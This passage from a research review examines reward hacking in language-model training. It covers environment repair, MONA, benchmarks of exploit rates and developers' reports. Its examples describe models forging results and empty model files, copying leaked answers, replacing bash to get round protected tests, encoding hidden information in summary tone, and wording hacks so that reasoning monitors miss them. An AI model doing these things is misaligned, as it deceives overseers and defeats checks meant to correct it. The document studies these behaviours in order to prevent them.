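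| Repair, with patches copied to similar environments | 0.06% | 0% | 46.7% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model never hacked on the new tasks and had a Pass@8 of 24.2%.

The fall in the hacking rate from 36.9% to 0.06% during training does not by itself show that the model stopped trying to hack, because once a flaw is patched, attempts to exploit it fail the tests and are no longer counted as hacks. The new tasks are better evidence because their flaws were still open. The model trained with repair and copied patches never exploited them, despite 960 chances to do so, while the untreated model hacked in 83% of its attempts. Both models had the same opportunity to hack at test time but differed in whether hacking kept earning reward during training, the factor that should matter under the incentive account.

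Giving flagged attempts zero reward, as Xiaomi does with confirmed hacks, also stopped hacking when the penalty used the same detector as repair. So did masking, which leaves flagged attempts out of the update. But models trained with repair were better at solving tasks without hacking. The detector wrongly flagged correct but slow programs that timed out in the clean sandbox, so the penalty gave zero reward to more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks. Masking avoided penalizing valid solutions, but it left 18% of groups with no differences in reward to learn from.

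The gaps in Pass@8 between repair and these two methods, 8.4 and 6.7 points, are statistically significant across tasks (p = 0.015 and 0.043). But these tests don't account for variation between training runs, and every run used the same random seed. Repeating the runs could shrink or reverse the gaps. The difference between 83% and zero is much harder to attribute to chance, especially since several separate runs reproduced it.

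Penalising hacks that a monitor detected from the model's reasoning did not prevent hacking. After step 67, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of hacks. In one example, the model described loading test data as "preheating" a cache. The share of passing attempts in which the code matched the stated reasoning fell from 97% to 32%. A monitor that saw only the code, without comments, prevented hacking but wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions.

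Removing every flagged task did no better. One false alarm among 16 attempts was enough to remove a task, and by step 55 only five of the 256 tasks were left. Hacking rose sharply almost immediately afterwards.

Repair also depended on timing. Before training, Qwen3-32B could fix only nine of the 256 repositories, and the model trained on them hacked about as often as the one trained without repairs (37.2% of attempts in training and 84.7% on new tasks). Copying the early patches to similar repositories brought the number secured to 192. Hacking then stayed rare even though 64 repositories kept their flaws, so closing most of the loopholes was apparently enough to keep hacking from becoming common in the rest.

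Late repair was far less successful. The researchers took a model that had already learned to hack under the reasoning penalty and trained it for 80 steps in repaired environments. Hacking in training fell from 88% to zero within two steps, though this again partly reflects how they count it. On new tasks with open flaws, the model still hacked in 86% of attempts. The reward seems to better explain how a model learns to hack than why it continues. Hacking may persist partly because a failed hack receives no negative advantage when the whole group fails.

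### Flaws the model or the detector had not met

Lu and colleagues also tested the models on 64 tasks, each with one of two loopholes absent from training. In half of them, a leftover file in a hidden directory contained the test data. In the other half, the expected results were in an encoded environment variable, a setting that programs can read as they run.

The original model exploited neither loophole. After training without a countermeasure, it used the hidden file in 52% of attempts but never used the environment variable. The hidden-file result is some of the clearest evidence that learned cheating can spread to access-seeking, although the training tasks had already rewarded reading exposed test data in more obvious places.

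Models trained with repair exploited neither loophole. The untreated model also ignored the environment variable, so that result is only weak evidence that repair works. Models trained with masking or the detector-based penalty never used the hidden file either, so repair had no advantage over those methods in this test.

Another experiment used 32 tasks with a flaw that the detector misses. The tests were protected and no answers were leaked, but each task had only two or three visible test cases. The model learned formulas that fitted those cases. In one task, the visible inputs were 3 and 7, and the answer to both was 1. The model returned 1 for every number one less than a power of two, which is wrong for 15.

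Such a program does not touch any protected file and behaves the same in a clean sandbox. The original detector led to only one patch, and hacking stayed at 22%. The researchers then had the system generate five extra inputs per problem and compare the answers that passing programs gave on them. Disagreements led to 88 patches that added tests, and hacking fell to 2.1%. Pass@8 on new tasks was 35% with or without the extra inputs, so reducing hacking did not improve ability in this case.

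Repair should do little damage to instrumental competence, since legitimate solutions still earn full reward. On the hardest training tasks, the model's genuine success rate rose more than eightfold. A careless patch could still hide a file or lock a directory that some legitimate solutions need, and the third check catches this only if one of the known solutions uses that file or directory. The experiment also can't show how repair affects skills such as reading logs or recovering from a failed command, because the model submits all its edits in one turn. Testing those skills would require persistent sandboxes, which Lu and colleagues leave to future work.

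### Rewarding each step by itself

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, left the loopholes open and removed the delayed payoff. MONA stands for *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action $a_t$ with its immediate reward and everything that follows. MONA credits it with

$$r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

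In the invented task, getting access to the directory of solutions raised the chance of success at the next step by up to half a point. Under MONA, the reward for the first step excludes that gain and depends only on the overseer's evaluation of the step, so an agent has no reason to seek access that the overseer would disapprove of, however much it would help.

To train this way, the developer cuts each rollout into one-step episodes, adds the approval score to each and runs the usual update. Each episode is then close to a contextual bandit problem, with the history so far as the context and the next action as the choice. Earlier actions still determine which contexts come up, though, so an agent that happens to set up a hack can learn to finish it.

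In a causal influence diagram, later rewards no longer count as reward nodes for the current action, so no path runs from that action through the future to anything the agent is maximising. A path still runs through the overseer's opinion, which gives the agent an incentive to make a bad step look promising.

### Three tests of MONA

Two of the experiments gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, two-step tasks. In the first experiment, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that is scored on those tests. Another model judges whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the problem.

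After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, the test used a list that was already in order, and the program returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. MONA gave it no incentive to write trivial tests, since the judge would score a varied set just as highly and the later reward for passing the tests didn't count towards the first step. Across ten runs of each method, MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues give these results only as curves.

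Gemini could already solve such problems, so the prompt told it to be a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution, to leave room for improvement. The researchers believe this artificial starting point affected exploration in subtle ways.

In the second experiment, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. The correct answers in this invented dataset match nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so a model that relies on cash flow can average at most

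$$0.7-0.3=0.4$$

MONA came close to this limit and ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's performance dropped sharply, while MONA's barely changed.

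A monitor penalised mentions of nationality, but the penalty may not have caused the coded summaries. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded Gemini for mentioning nationality, but it still used the code. They suspect that Gemini was reluctant to mention nationality even before the training.

The third experiment is a small grid called Camera Dropbox. An agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box first, it can push in both and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from data released with the original study:

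| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In the grid, Farquhar and colleagues also varied how many future steps counted in evaluating each action. The more steps they included, the more often the agent blocked the camera. When blocking the camera required more boxes, and so more steps, the agent did it only at longer horizons. We would expect this if the delayed payoff causes the behaviour.

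A further test started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA replaced this with the intended behaviour in about as many steps as learning the task from scratch. The agent could still block the camera, so the drop in blocking reflected a change in behaviour, whereas with late repair the drop came partly from how blocking was counted. But the test used a small network in the same grid where it was trained, and an established habit in a language model may be harder to remove.

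### What approval costs and where it fails

A system trained with MONA can still learn instrumental steps that an overseer recognises as useful. Installing a missing package or reading a log would earn approval, even though neither solves the task by itself. A useful step earns no extra reward if the overseer doesn't understand it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which experts at first took for a mistake. A system trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move.

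MONA provably loses nothing if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would get. If the approval instead reflects the future reward an expert would get, the trained agent provably does at least as well as the expert. Real approval is less accurate. Without approval, the agent in the grid needed a longer horizon to learn the task. The researchers think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first. MONA would also be laborious in a sandbox, where an episode of 80 actions needs 80 judgements.

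Approval that depends on outcomes can bring the hacking back. In one version of the loan task, each summary's score depended on whether a frozen copy of the model made the right decision after reading it. The model being trained soon learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries. An overseer who runs an agent's code to see whether a step worked could also be letting outcomes affect approval.

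Heath replaced the ideal approval with classifiers trained to predict whether an action leads to the intended behaviour or to hacking. The best version produced no hacking, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that rarely completes the task has had little chance to find the hack, so the result doesn't yet show that learned approval is safe.

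MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that returns the expected answer for each test. The single-submission tricks that Hu and colleagues' models learned would earn just as much reward. And if a developer trains several models with MONA and keeps the one with the highest total score, selection between runs could favour longer plans again, as it did in Krueger and colleagues' game.

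### Protecting a chosen part of the environment

MONA stops an action from earning credit through anything that happens later. The path-specific objectives that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022 block only the credit that comes through parts of the environment marked as delicate. An action can still earn credit through its other later effects, so an agent can learn multi-step skills from outcomes without an overseer approving each step.

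In the simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and a shortcut earns 10, but a person is standing on the shortcut. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the shortcut. To prevent this, the designers mark the person's position as delicate and train the agent as if that position never changed. Under that assumption, the shortcut stays blocked even if the agent pushes the person, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route.

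The agent still reacts to changes it did not intend. When the researchers made 10% of its actions random, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then chose the shortcut, which raised its average reward to 1.43. A coding agent trained this way might well exploit a test that was already broken, though it would have no reason to weaken one itself.

The second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender and treated users' preferences as the delicate part. The method slowed the drift in those preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but it could not stop the drift because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. Neither experiment involved a language model, though later work may have used one.

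In a sandbox, the method's effect on instrumental competence would depend on what the designer marks as delicate. If only the test files are delicate, the agent still has reasons to install packages and edit source code, but if the whole file system is delicate, it has no reason to repair anything. A narrow choice can also leave out something important. GPT-OSS 120b got around protected tests by replacing `bash`, and marking only the test files as delicate would not have removed the incentive to do that.

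## Comparisons of finished models and training checkpoints

Most of the training experiments used small open models and environments built to be hackable. Companies rarely publish the environments they train their models in, so outsiders usually have to test the finished model and infer what training did to it. Some developers also release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. Researchers can test these to see when a behaviour appears or fades.

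### Thirteen models with a shortcut within reach

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark uses tasks that a model can solve honestly, unlike ImpossibleBench, where any pass is a cheat. The agent has a shell, a Python interpreter and 15 minutes in a sandbox without a network connection. The tasks come in four families of six steps each: building a data pipeline, searching logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. A grader outside the sandbox recomputes the correct results. Separately, a set of rules goes through the record of commands and file accesses, looking for six kinds of exploit:

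| Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Takes answers from files that sit near the task but aren't part of it |
| Tampering | Changes code or settings that affect the measurement |
| Sequence manipulation | Skips required steps and forges their results |
| Proxy gaming | Exploits a weak output check or a stand-in measure, such as a self-reported running time |
| Special-casing | Fits the visible checks but not the general problem |
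| Denial of evaluation | Crashes or stalls the grader to avoid a bad score |

In one episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, select features, split the data, train a model and evaluate it. It read the script that checks submissions and worked out that the script never loads the trained model. The script only confirms that a model file exists and that a report contains three numbers. R1-Zero wrote three plausible but made-up numbers into the report and saved an empty model file. The submission passed the visible checks, so it would have earned full reward from a trainer that relied on them. It failed only when the grader recomputed the results on hidden data.

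R1-Zero's reasoning described this as producing a valid submission in limited time. Among models that display their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale. Sequence manipulation was the most common category, at 31% of exploits, followed by leakage at 24%.

The rates for all 13 models, on the standard tasks and on harder versions, were:

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploits, standard | Exploits, harder |
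|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
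| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Small differences between adjacent models in the table mean little, because each model made only a few hundred scored attempts.

### Longer chains and tighter sandboxes

Thaman also linked steps into chains of up to seven, where each step depends on files from the previous one. Exploit rates stayed low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately for three or four, and jumped at five.

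Some increase is unavoidable. If an agent has the same small chance $p$ of cheating at every step, the chance that a chain of $n$ steps contains a cheat is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 1%, this gives 1% for one step and about 5% for five. But the formula predicts a smooth rise, so it can't explain the jump. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step in each family, the first that the grader checks in a way the agent can't reproduce. The type of step may therefore matter more than the length of the chain, and moving the hidden check to the second step would test this. The sample is also small, with five chains per model at each length, or 65 per length across all models. The average rate of 8.1% at length five is therefore about five chains if each counts once.

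In another experiment, Thaman tightened the sandbox in four ways:

| Sandbox | Exploit rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the steps | 5.2% |
| A check on each step | 4.4% |
| Fewer accessible files | 4.1% |
| Stricter, protected grading | 3.8% |
| All four together | 0.8% |

The full set lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7% of the original rate. Task success barely changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after, so the measures did not noticeably get in the way of honest work. (The 6.5% is higher than 4.6%, the plain average of the standard rates for the 13 models, so this comparison probably used a different mix of tasks.)

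As with the repaired environments, the lower rate doesn't show that the models were less inclined to cheat. In the log task where o3 copied the grader's answers, the agent solved the problem honestly once the folder was gone. Researchers also have to count failed attempts to cheat if they want to measure inclination in a restrictive sandbox.

### Searching for a fix that isn't there

Gui did this in *Coding or Cheating?* with 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui chose them from a larger pool because models sometimes solved them and sometimes failed, which suggests that they are near the limit of what the models can do. Each model tried each task three times in a read-only sandbox, where it could inspect the code and propose a fix but not edit anything. The sandbox had no network connection and did not include the published fix.

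Gui sorts the searches into three levels. At the first level, a model looks for later commits on other branches or tries to download the fix. At the second, it looks through Git's internal storage for commits that no branch points to. At the third and highest, it searches the disk outside the repository or probes the sandbox's boundaries.

The next table counts the tasks on which each model searched installed packages in at least one of its three runs, based on Gui's task-by-task results. It covers nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks and omits the build repair task, where such a search is ordinary engineering.

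| Model | Any search | Git's internal storage | Rest of the disk or sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6 Flash | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Models also made many searches in the Linux tasks, although Claude Opus 4.8 made none there. In two of the 20 tasks, no model searched. One task was to correct a malformed email address, and the other was to supply a missing file-type label. Both were among the tasks whose rewards varied least.

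DeepSeek V4.1 Flash searched most extensively for an existing fix on a Linux task about a race condition, a bug that depends on the timing of two operations. It looked for another copy of the source code on the disk, then considered whether the repository's origin held later commits. It reasoned that this was a benchmark, that benchmark builders often clone a repository at its starting commit, and that the clone might contain the fix. It then searched for unreachable commits, tested the network connection and looked through cached packages. When none of this worked, it returned to the task. GLM-5.3 Flash searched less on an FFmpeg task. It recalled that a fix existed, tried to download the current source, confirmed that the download had failed, looked for other branches, and then worked out a fix from the code.

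The counts probably overstate how often models were trying to cheat. Listing a system directory such as `/usr/include` is enough to reach the highest level, and on one of its five tasks DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did nothing more suspicious than that. A model that can't run a build or a test also has fewer legitimate ways to make progress. Gui describes no instruction against looking for the published fix, and cites other audits in which naming the forbidden sources reduced such searches. The results are therefore better evidence of what models do without an explicit rule than of whether they would break one.

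Even so, the differences between models are large. All of them had the same tools and instructions, so most of the gap between zero tasks and eight must come from the models themselves.

### What can differ between two finished models

Gui blames training environments that leaked answers, but no developer in the comparison has published enough about its environments for anyone to test this. Claude Opus 4.8's clean record could mean that Anthropic's environments didn't leak answers, that Anthropic penalised such searches, or that later training discouraged them.

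Thaman's results raise the same problem. At each of the four companies, the model that leans more towards reasoning training exploited more often. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 0.9% of attempts and o3 in 11.8%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 0.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.6%. Thaman acknowledges that these comparisons are correlational. The Anthropic result also depends on how one labels the models. Thaman counts Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 3.9%, as leaning more towards reasoning than the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, at zero. Someone who ordered the two models by date would conclude that Anthropic had reduced exploits over time.

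Differences in capability also make exploit rates harder to compare. Capability alone doesn't explain the rates, since Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed about the same share of tasks but had exploit rates of zero and 11.8%, respectively. But a stronger model can find more shortcuts and also needs them less. On the harder tasks, a successful honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12, and every model's exploit rate rose. Two models with the same inclination to cheat could therefore have different exploit rates because one finds the honest route easier.

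Later safety training can also hide what earlier training taught, so researchers cannot tell directly from a finished model whether it never learned a habit or learned one that was later suppressed. Thaman suggests that safety training suppresses exploits in the newer Claude models only while honest solutions stay manageable, because the models' exploit rates rise from zero to 1.8% and 1.2% on the harder tasks. Both increases fit the general pattern, but neither is statistically significant by itself.

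### Two models with the same starting point

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero are a better match. Both began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, so they have the same architecture and pretraining. V3 then became an ordinary chat model, while R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning. On identical tasks, V3 exploited in 0.6% of attempts and R1-Zero in 13.9%.

The gap between V3 and R1-Zero is too large to be chance. The confidence intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. These intervals are consistent with about 275 scored attempts per model, which would mean one or two exploits by V3 and around 38 by R1-Zero.

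Thaman also points out that R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four task families. This breakdown is harder to trust. The paper reports a rate between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3 in every family, but each family has ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.7%. The family rates must involve some weighting or adjustment that the paper doesn't explain.

The cause of the gap is less certain. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in their entire post-training, not just in reinforcement learning. Thaman describes V3's post-training as focused on supervised fine-tuning, or training on example answers. But *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's own paper, states that V3 also had reinforcement learning. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of post-training that both include reinforcement learning.

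V3's training also taught it to follow instructions, which R1-Zero never practised outside reasoning problems. On an instruction-following benchmark, R1-Zero scored 46.6%, compared with 83.3% for the later DeepSeek-R1, which had further fine-tuning and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Some of R1-Zero's exploits may come from this gap in its training. Its tendency to skip steps may predate its reinforcement learning, which did nothing to remove it.

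Testing DeepSeek-R1, which has been released, on the same benchmark would help explain the difference between V3 and R1-Zero. R1 had the same kind of reasoning training as R1-Zero, plus the later stages. If its exploit rate were close to V3's, instruction and preference training would be the more likely reason for V3's low rate. If it were close to R1-Zero's, the reasoning training would be a more likely explanation for the difference.

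### R1-Zero never trained in a sandbox

R1-Zero's training was answer-only, so Thaman's comparison is not evidence that reinforcement learning in a stateful environment teaches models to exploit it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the paper, includes the full prompt template, which asks for a reasoning process followed by an answer. The model wrote 16 separate responses to each question. A program scored each one for correctness and format, and GRPO compared the scores. The model had no shell to use and no files to edit, and it received no observations while generating a response.

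*DeepSeek-R1* lists four kinds of reasoning data:

| Data | Questions | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 26,000 | A number, expression or equation |
| Coding | 17,000 competition problems and 8,000 bug fixes | A program or corrected code |
| Science | 22,000 | A multiple-choice option |
| Logic | 15,000 | An option or a number |

This list may not describe R1-Zero's training exactly. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which was 1.6 passes through the data according to the paper. That implies a dataset of 208,000 questions, more than twice as many as the table contains. The form of the tasks is clearer than their number, because R1-Zero's training used the same template and rule-based scoring throughout.

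A model can therefore exploit a sandbox without having learned to do so in one. R1-Zero forged files and read checking scripts in Thaman's tasks, although its reinforcement learning had never given it access to files or scripts. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports transfer in the opposite direction, where models that learned to cheat with tools went on to cheat without them.

This could have come about in at least two ways. First, R1-Zero may have learned to target checkers during training. DeepSeek ran the model's coding answers against test cases, and other models have learned to beat such tests with a single submission. *DeepSeek-R1* does not say whether the submitted programs could interfere with the process that tested them, and it reports no such hacks in R1-Zero's training. As a precaution, DeepSeek scored reasoning tasks with fixed rules because it had found that learned reward models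 are open to reward hacking in large training runs.

The other possibility is that R1-Zero learned about scripts, graders and shortcuts from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning made it more persistent in looking for a result that counts as correct. V3 had the same knowledge, but its chat training may have discouraged using it this way. Both explanations could be partly right, and the exploit rates alone aren't enough to distinguish them.

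Thaman reports that R1-Zero completed 81.2% of tasks by calling tools, more than V3 did. This is surprisingly good for a model with no reinforcement learning on tool use. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, even the finished R1 can't use tools such as search engines and calculators, and it had little reinforcement learning on software engineering. An independent rerun of R1-Zero would therefore be especially useful.

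### Following one model through training

Comparing checkpoints from a single training run avoids many of the differences between finished models. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization (DPO), and at 14 points during and after RLVR. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

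Alparslan and colleagues used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios introduced in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025). That paper examined whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The scenarios cover behaviours that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, such as avoiding shutdown, breaking into computer systems, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. He, Li and colleagues compared models trained by different methods, so their comparison has the same weakness as other comparisons of finished models. Alparslan and colleagues instead kept the scenarios and the model family fixed and varied only the stage of training.

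GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour. These are seven of the 16 checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Responses flagged, of 76 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After DPO | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| RLVR, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 24–45% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| RLVR, step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 28–49% |
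| RLVR, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| RLVR, final | 9 | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise early in RLVR followed by a fall. The fall is convincing as a description of GPT-4o's scores, because it continues over several checkpoints and the difference between the fine-tuned and final models is statistically significant (the p-values range from 0.009 to 0.03, partly because the abstract and main text differ). The score of a larger, 32-billion-parameter model in the same family also fell, from 35.5% after fine-tuning to 22.4% at the end.

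The early rise is much weaker evidence about RLVR. Most of it happened during DPO, before RLVR began. From the end of DPO to the peak at step 200, the count rose by only six responses. At step 175 it was below its level at the end of DPO, and at step 275 it was back at that level. A single noisy measurement could produce this peak.

There is also a problem with the second judge. Alparslan and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the same responses, and report that the two judges agreed on an average of 68.75% of them. Agreement was lowest at the peak, at 55.3%, and highest for the final model, at 88.2%. That looks like moderate agreement that improves as the responses get clearer. But a judge that never flagged anything would agree with GPT-4o on every response that GPT-4o left unflagged, which gives almost the same figures:

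| Checkpoint | Reported agreement | Agreement if the second judge flagged nothing |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| RLVR, step 200 | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| RLVR, final | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Average of all 16 | 68.75% | 68.3% |

The average difference between the judges' scores was 0.303 after fine-tuning and 0.224 for the final model, the same as GPT-4o's average scores at those checkpoints. This suggests that Gemini scored almost every response near zero. If so, agreement rose simply because GPT-4o flagged fewer responses, and the trend depends on one judge. Having people score a sample, as Alparslan and colleagues recommend, would show which judge was more accurate.

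The 1,024-token limit on responses could also matter. In DeepSeek's training, R1-Zero's responses grew steadily from hundreds of tokens to thousands. If OLMo-3's did too, the limit would have cut off more responses before the model reached its plan, leaving the judge less to flag. Counting the unfinished responses at each checkpoint would show whether this happened.

### Describing a plan and carrying it out

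InstrumentalEval scores what a model writes about a situation. In one scenario, an AI system is organising a climate conference and learns that influential sceptics plan to attend. The model must describe how it would handle them, including any steps that people might not notice. It has no attendee list to change or invitations to cancel. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), which uses the same 76 scenarios, counts a response as convergent if it proposes or endorses an instrumental strategy.

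In some scenarios, writing a response is closer to taking an action. In one, the model plays the manager of a three-person project. A team member falls ill on the first day, the boss may replace the manager if the project falls behind, and the model has to write the day's report. Writing a misleading report would itself be deception. But for shutdown, hacking and self-copying, the benchmark can record only a description of the act or a stated intention.

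A model's descriptions can differ from its conduct. R1-Zero forged its report while describing the work as a valid submission and never mentioned evading anyone, so a judge looking for mentions of deception could easily miss the forgery. A model might also describe a scheme because the prompt seems to invite one, but never try anything similar with real tools.

OLMo-3 and R1-Zero were both trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), yet OLMo-3's instrumental score ended lower than it started, while R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate in its comparison. These results may be compatible. Training that rewards correct answers does little to encourage writing about avoiding shutdown, so such text may become rarer. The same training could still make a model more likely to produce whatever a checker will accept. Unlike R1-Zero, OLMo-3 also had preference training before RLVR.

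Researchers could measure both stated plans and exploits in the same model, because OLMo-3's intermediate checkpoints are public. They could run each checkpoint on InstrumentalEval and on tasks with real files and a flawed checker to see whether the two rise and fall together. A model with 7 billion parameters might fail Thaman's main tasks too often to give a clear result, but the benchmark's small tasks, such as validating dates or counting functions, would suit it better. Researchers would also have to report task success at every checkpoint, since a model that gets better at using tools will also find more shortcuts.

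## What developers report from their own training runs

Outsiders can't tell from a finished model what its developer's training environments rewarded. Some developers have published partial accounts, either in technical reports on new models or after an incident. They most often describe a mundane kind of misconduct, in which an agent assigned to fix a bug finds a fix someone else has written and copies it.

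### Copying a fix that already exists

Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* gives one example from each of five open-source Python projects:

| Project | Requested repair | What the agent went looking for |
|---|---|---|
| pytest | Imports that break on Windows | A newer release, whose source code it read |
| Astropy | A misleading error about a missing column | The current version of the affected file |
| Matplotlib | Hidden axis labels that reappear | A copy of the latest source code |
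| Django | A form field that ignores which of its parts are required | The original bug report and the changes linked to it |
| Sphinx | An unwanted return type in class documentation | A list of newer releases |

All five searches were useful for raising the score, because a patch copied from the published fix should pass the tests. The Sphinx case is also a clear instrumental strategy, since listing the releases doesn't repair anything itself but helps the agent find a repair. Whether the searches were access-seeking depends on the rules at the time. Xiaomi's prepared environments forbid retrieving existing solutions, but if these rollouts came before that rule, the agents took a shortcut that was not yet forbidden.

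In response, Xiaomi turned early cases into training examples in which the model identifies its faulty reasoning, revises that step and continues from the task description. Xiaomi reports that this improved the model's alignment but gives no figure. It also removed build logs, leftover patches, compiled copies and later commits from the environments, and restricted network access.

A separate "hack agent" then tried to cheat in the cleaned environments. It started from known tricks and found many others that the developers had not seen in training or removed. The developers repeated the cleaning and the search until the agent found no working exploit in any environment. This makes the environments safe against an attacker about as good as the hack agent, but a better one might still find an exploit.

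During the final training runs, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of rollouts. With about 25,000 rollouts per step, that could still mean almost 500 hacks per step. The grader confirms a hack when it finds evidence that the solution depended on an outside or leaked answer, so the figure may leave out other ways of gaming the tests.

Some of those other ways appeared when Xiaomi trained the smaller of its two models on coding tasks with and without the online grader. The grader cancels the reward for confirmed hacks and shifts credit towards the better solutions among those that pass. Models trained without it increasingly hid errors, relaxed validation checks and changed configuration files specifically for the evaluation, while those trained with it tended to write smaller patches that stayed within the request.

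This is stronger evidence than most developers' reports offer, because it compares two versions of the same training. It suggests that rewarding only passed tests strengthened workarounds in realistic environments. But Xiaomi gives no counts for these behaviours, and the grader both punishes hacks and rewards quality, so the comparison can't show which of the two caused the difference.

### How much a leaked solution pays

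*MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents earned reward by copying finished code. The team, from Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, trained 27-billion-parameter Qwen models on several kinds of task at once. In one kind, CodeWorld, the agent adds a feature to a software project, often by changing several files, and earns reward only if every required test passes. Some environments still contained the finished code, for example in build folders or installed copies of the project.

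In one early run, the agent exploited such leaks in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84% of the rewarded ones. These two figures are enough to compare the success rates of rollouts that exploited a leak and rollouts that didn't:

$$\frac{P(\text{reward}\mid\text{leak used})}{P(\text{reward}\mid\text{no leak used})}=\frac{0.4284/0.1233}{0.5716/0.8767}\approx 5.3$$

Rollouts that used a leak therefore earned reward about five times as often as the others. The training algorithm compares attempts at the same task, so this ratio would overstate the pressure to copy if the leaks were mostly in easy tasks. But most CodeWorld tasks were hard. In an initial screening, another model failed all eight attempts at 83% of them. On tasks that hard, the algorithm compares a copied solution with few honest successes.

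The team found the behaviour in its rollouts, removed the leaks it had identified and protected the test files. The 12.33% comes from a single early run, so it doesn't indicate how common copying is in other developers' training.

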